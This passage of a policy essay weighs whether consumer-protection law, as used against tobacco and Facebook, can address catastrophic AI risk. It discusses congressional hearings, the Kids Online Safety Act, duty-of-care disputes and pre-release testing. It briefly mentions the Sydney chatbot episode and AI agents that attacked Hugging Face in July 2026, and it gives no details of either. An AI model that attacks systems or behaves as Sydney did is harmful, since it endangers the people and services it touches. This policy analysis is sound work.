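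Consumer protection also doesn't explain the framework's export controls, which came from worries about China and Russia. One of Blumenthal's largest cases, his suit against Microsoft for abusing its monopoly, had no obvious influence either. The framework doesn't address monopoly, although Hawley was worried about it too. Microsoft later supplied the framework's most supportive witness.

### Whether consumer protection suits catastrophic risk

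Consumer protection has a popular appeal that technical arguments about AI control have rarely had. During Haugen's testimony, Blumenthal read out a text message from a Connecticut parent whose daughter had developed an eating disorder. A senator from either party can respond to that parent without having an opinion about superhuman machines. Judges are also familiar with the tools of consumer protection because they have long dealt with defective products and deceptive claims.

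This support does not guarantee a law, as the Kids Online Safety Act shows. Haugen testified in October 2021 with internal documents, sympathetic victims and members of both parties on her side. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3, but five years after her testimony it was still not law. An equally slow response to the July 2023 hearing would come after July 2028, well beyond the two to three years in which Amodei expected AI to make large biological attacks much easier. The main tobacco settlement took even longer, coming 34 years after the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer.

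Some of the delay comes from how Congress works and would affect a bill about catastrophic risk too. But an AI law might also borrow the parts of the children's bill that caused trouble. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identified the duty of care as the point on which the two chambers differed. In September 2026 senators negotiating a separate AI safety bill wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies too. State enforcement of the children's bill had also caused a dispute. In February 2024 its sponsors removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care, after gay and transgender groups warned that some attorneys general would use it against material they disliked.

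Joe Mullin, a critic of the House package, made a related point in a post under Techdirt's *kids act* tag. He argued that companies facing complicated duties and legal risk would decide that checking everyone's age was the safest course, and he thought privacy and free expression would suffer. An AI company with a vague duty to avoid harm might likewise withdraw useful features that were never dangerous. Society might accept that loss for a model that could help with a pathogen, but it would not be justified for one that helps with algebra homework.

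The more basic difficulty is that product safety usually improves through failure. Smith and Hawley argued about this in September 2023, though their subject was children. Smith said Microsoft had released the chatbot to only 20,000 people at the time of the Sydney episode and fixed the problem the next day. He told Hawley that "technology does require real users", and that Microsoft was willing and able to fix things "in hours and days". Hawley answered, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig", and objected that such repairs came after the fact.

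Smith had a reasonable case for ordinary chatbots. Nobody can foresee everything that millions of people will type, and a company can learn from an embarrassing conversation with one adult without much harm being done. His reasoning fails for a model that explains how to make a virus, because fixing the model the next day doesn't take the instructions back from the person who received them. Hawley was talking about children, but his objection is stronger when applied to catastrophes. It also supports inspecting models before release, which he had doubted an agency could do.

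Another difficulty is that Blumenthal's method can only uncover dangers that companies already know about. It worked on tobacco companies and Facebook because their own researchers had studied the harm, so the evidence was in their files. Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI fits this pattern, because staff could see the flaws. Toner described the companies as saying that the science was too young for regulation, and replied that this meant they had no good way to be sure their systems wouldn't cause massive harm. If a developer hasn't discovered a danger, a subpoena would produce very little. The government would have to test the model or require the company to do so, which is roughly what Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2025.

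Consumer law also starts from the relationship between a seller and a buyer. A nutrition label helps because shoppers can choose another brand, but people cannot avoid an AI-enabled pandemic by choosing another chatbot. Saunders framed this as a matter of consent, telling the senators that when an organisation builds technology that "imposes significant risks on everyone", the public must have a part in deciding how to reduce them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not on sale, so neither labels nor recalls would have covered them.

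Defenders of the approach can use the law to answer some of these objections. In the tobacco cases, the states claimed for costs across whole populations, so they didn't have to name individual smokers. Federal law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers, so it can sometimes act before anyone is harmed. That standard would help most with common harms. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a pandemic that killed ten million people. That is 100,000 deaths on average, but a court might hesitate to call an injury likely when its probability was only 1%. The commission would also have to justify the 1% estimate, and AI experts disagree about such figures far more than tobacco experts disagree about the risks of smoking.

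Hartzog made the fullest case for using existing legal ideas. He urged the senators to regulate how companies design AI systems, and recommended two theories already familiar to courts. The first treats a product as defective if its design is unreasonably dangerous, even when it was made exactly as planned. This could cover a model that readily explains how to make a weapon. The second holds a company responsible for giving someone else the means to deceive people, and might apply to a firm that knowingly sold voice-cloning software to fraudsters. Because this theory was meant for fraud, a court would have to interpret it very broadly to cover an attack with a virus.

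Later in the hearing Hartzog went further than either theory. "You have to make it safe," he said. "And if you can't make it safe, it shouldn't exist." That standard is much closer to drug approval than to the tobacco litigation, because the company has to prove its product is safe before anyone is hurt. Consumer protection has included rules of this kind for decades, so a licence for AI could fit within it. But drug regulators can count on receiving an application before a product reaches patients, because companies want to sell it. An AI developer may get most of the value from a dangerous model by using it inside the company, and would then have no reason to apply unless the law also covered internal use.
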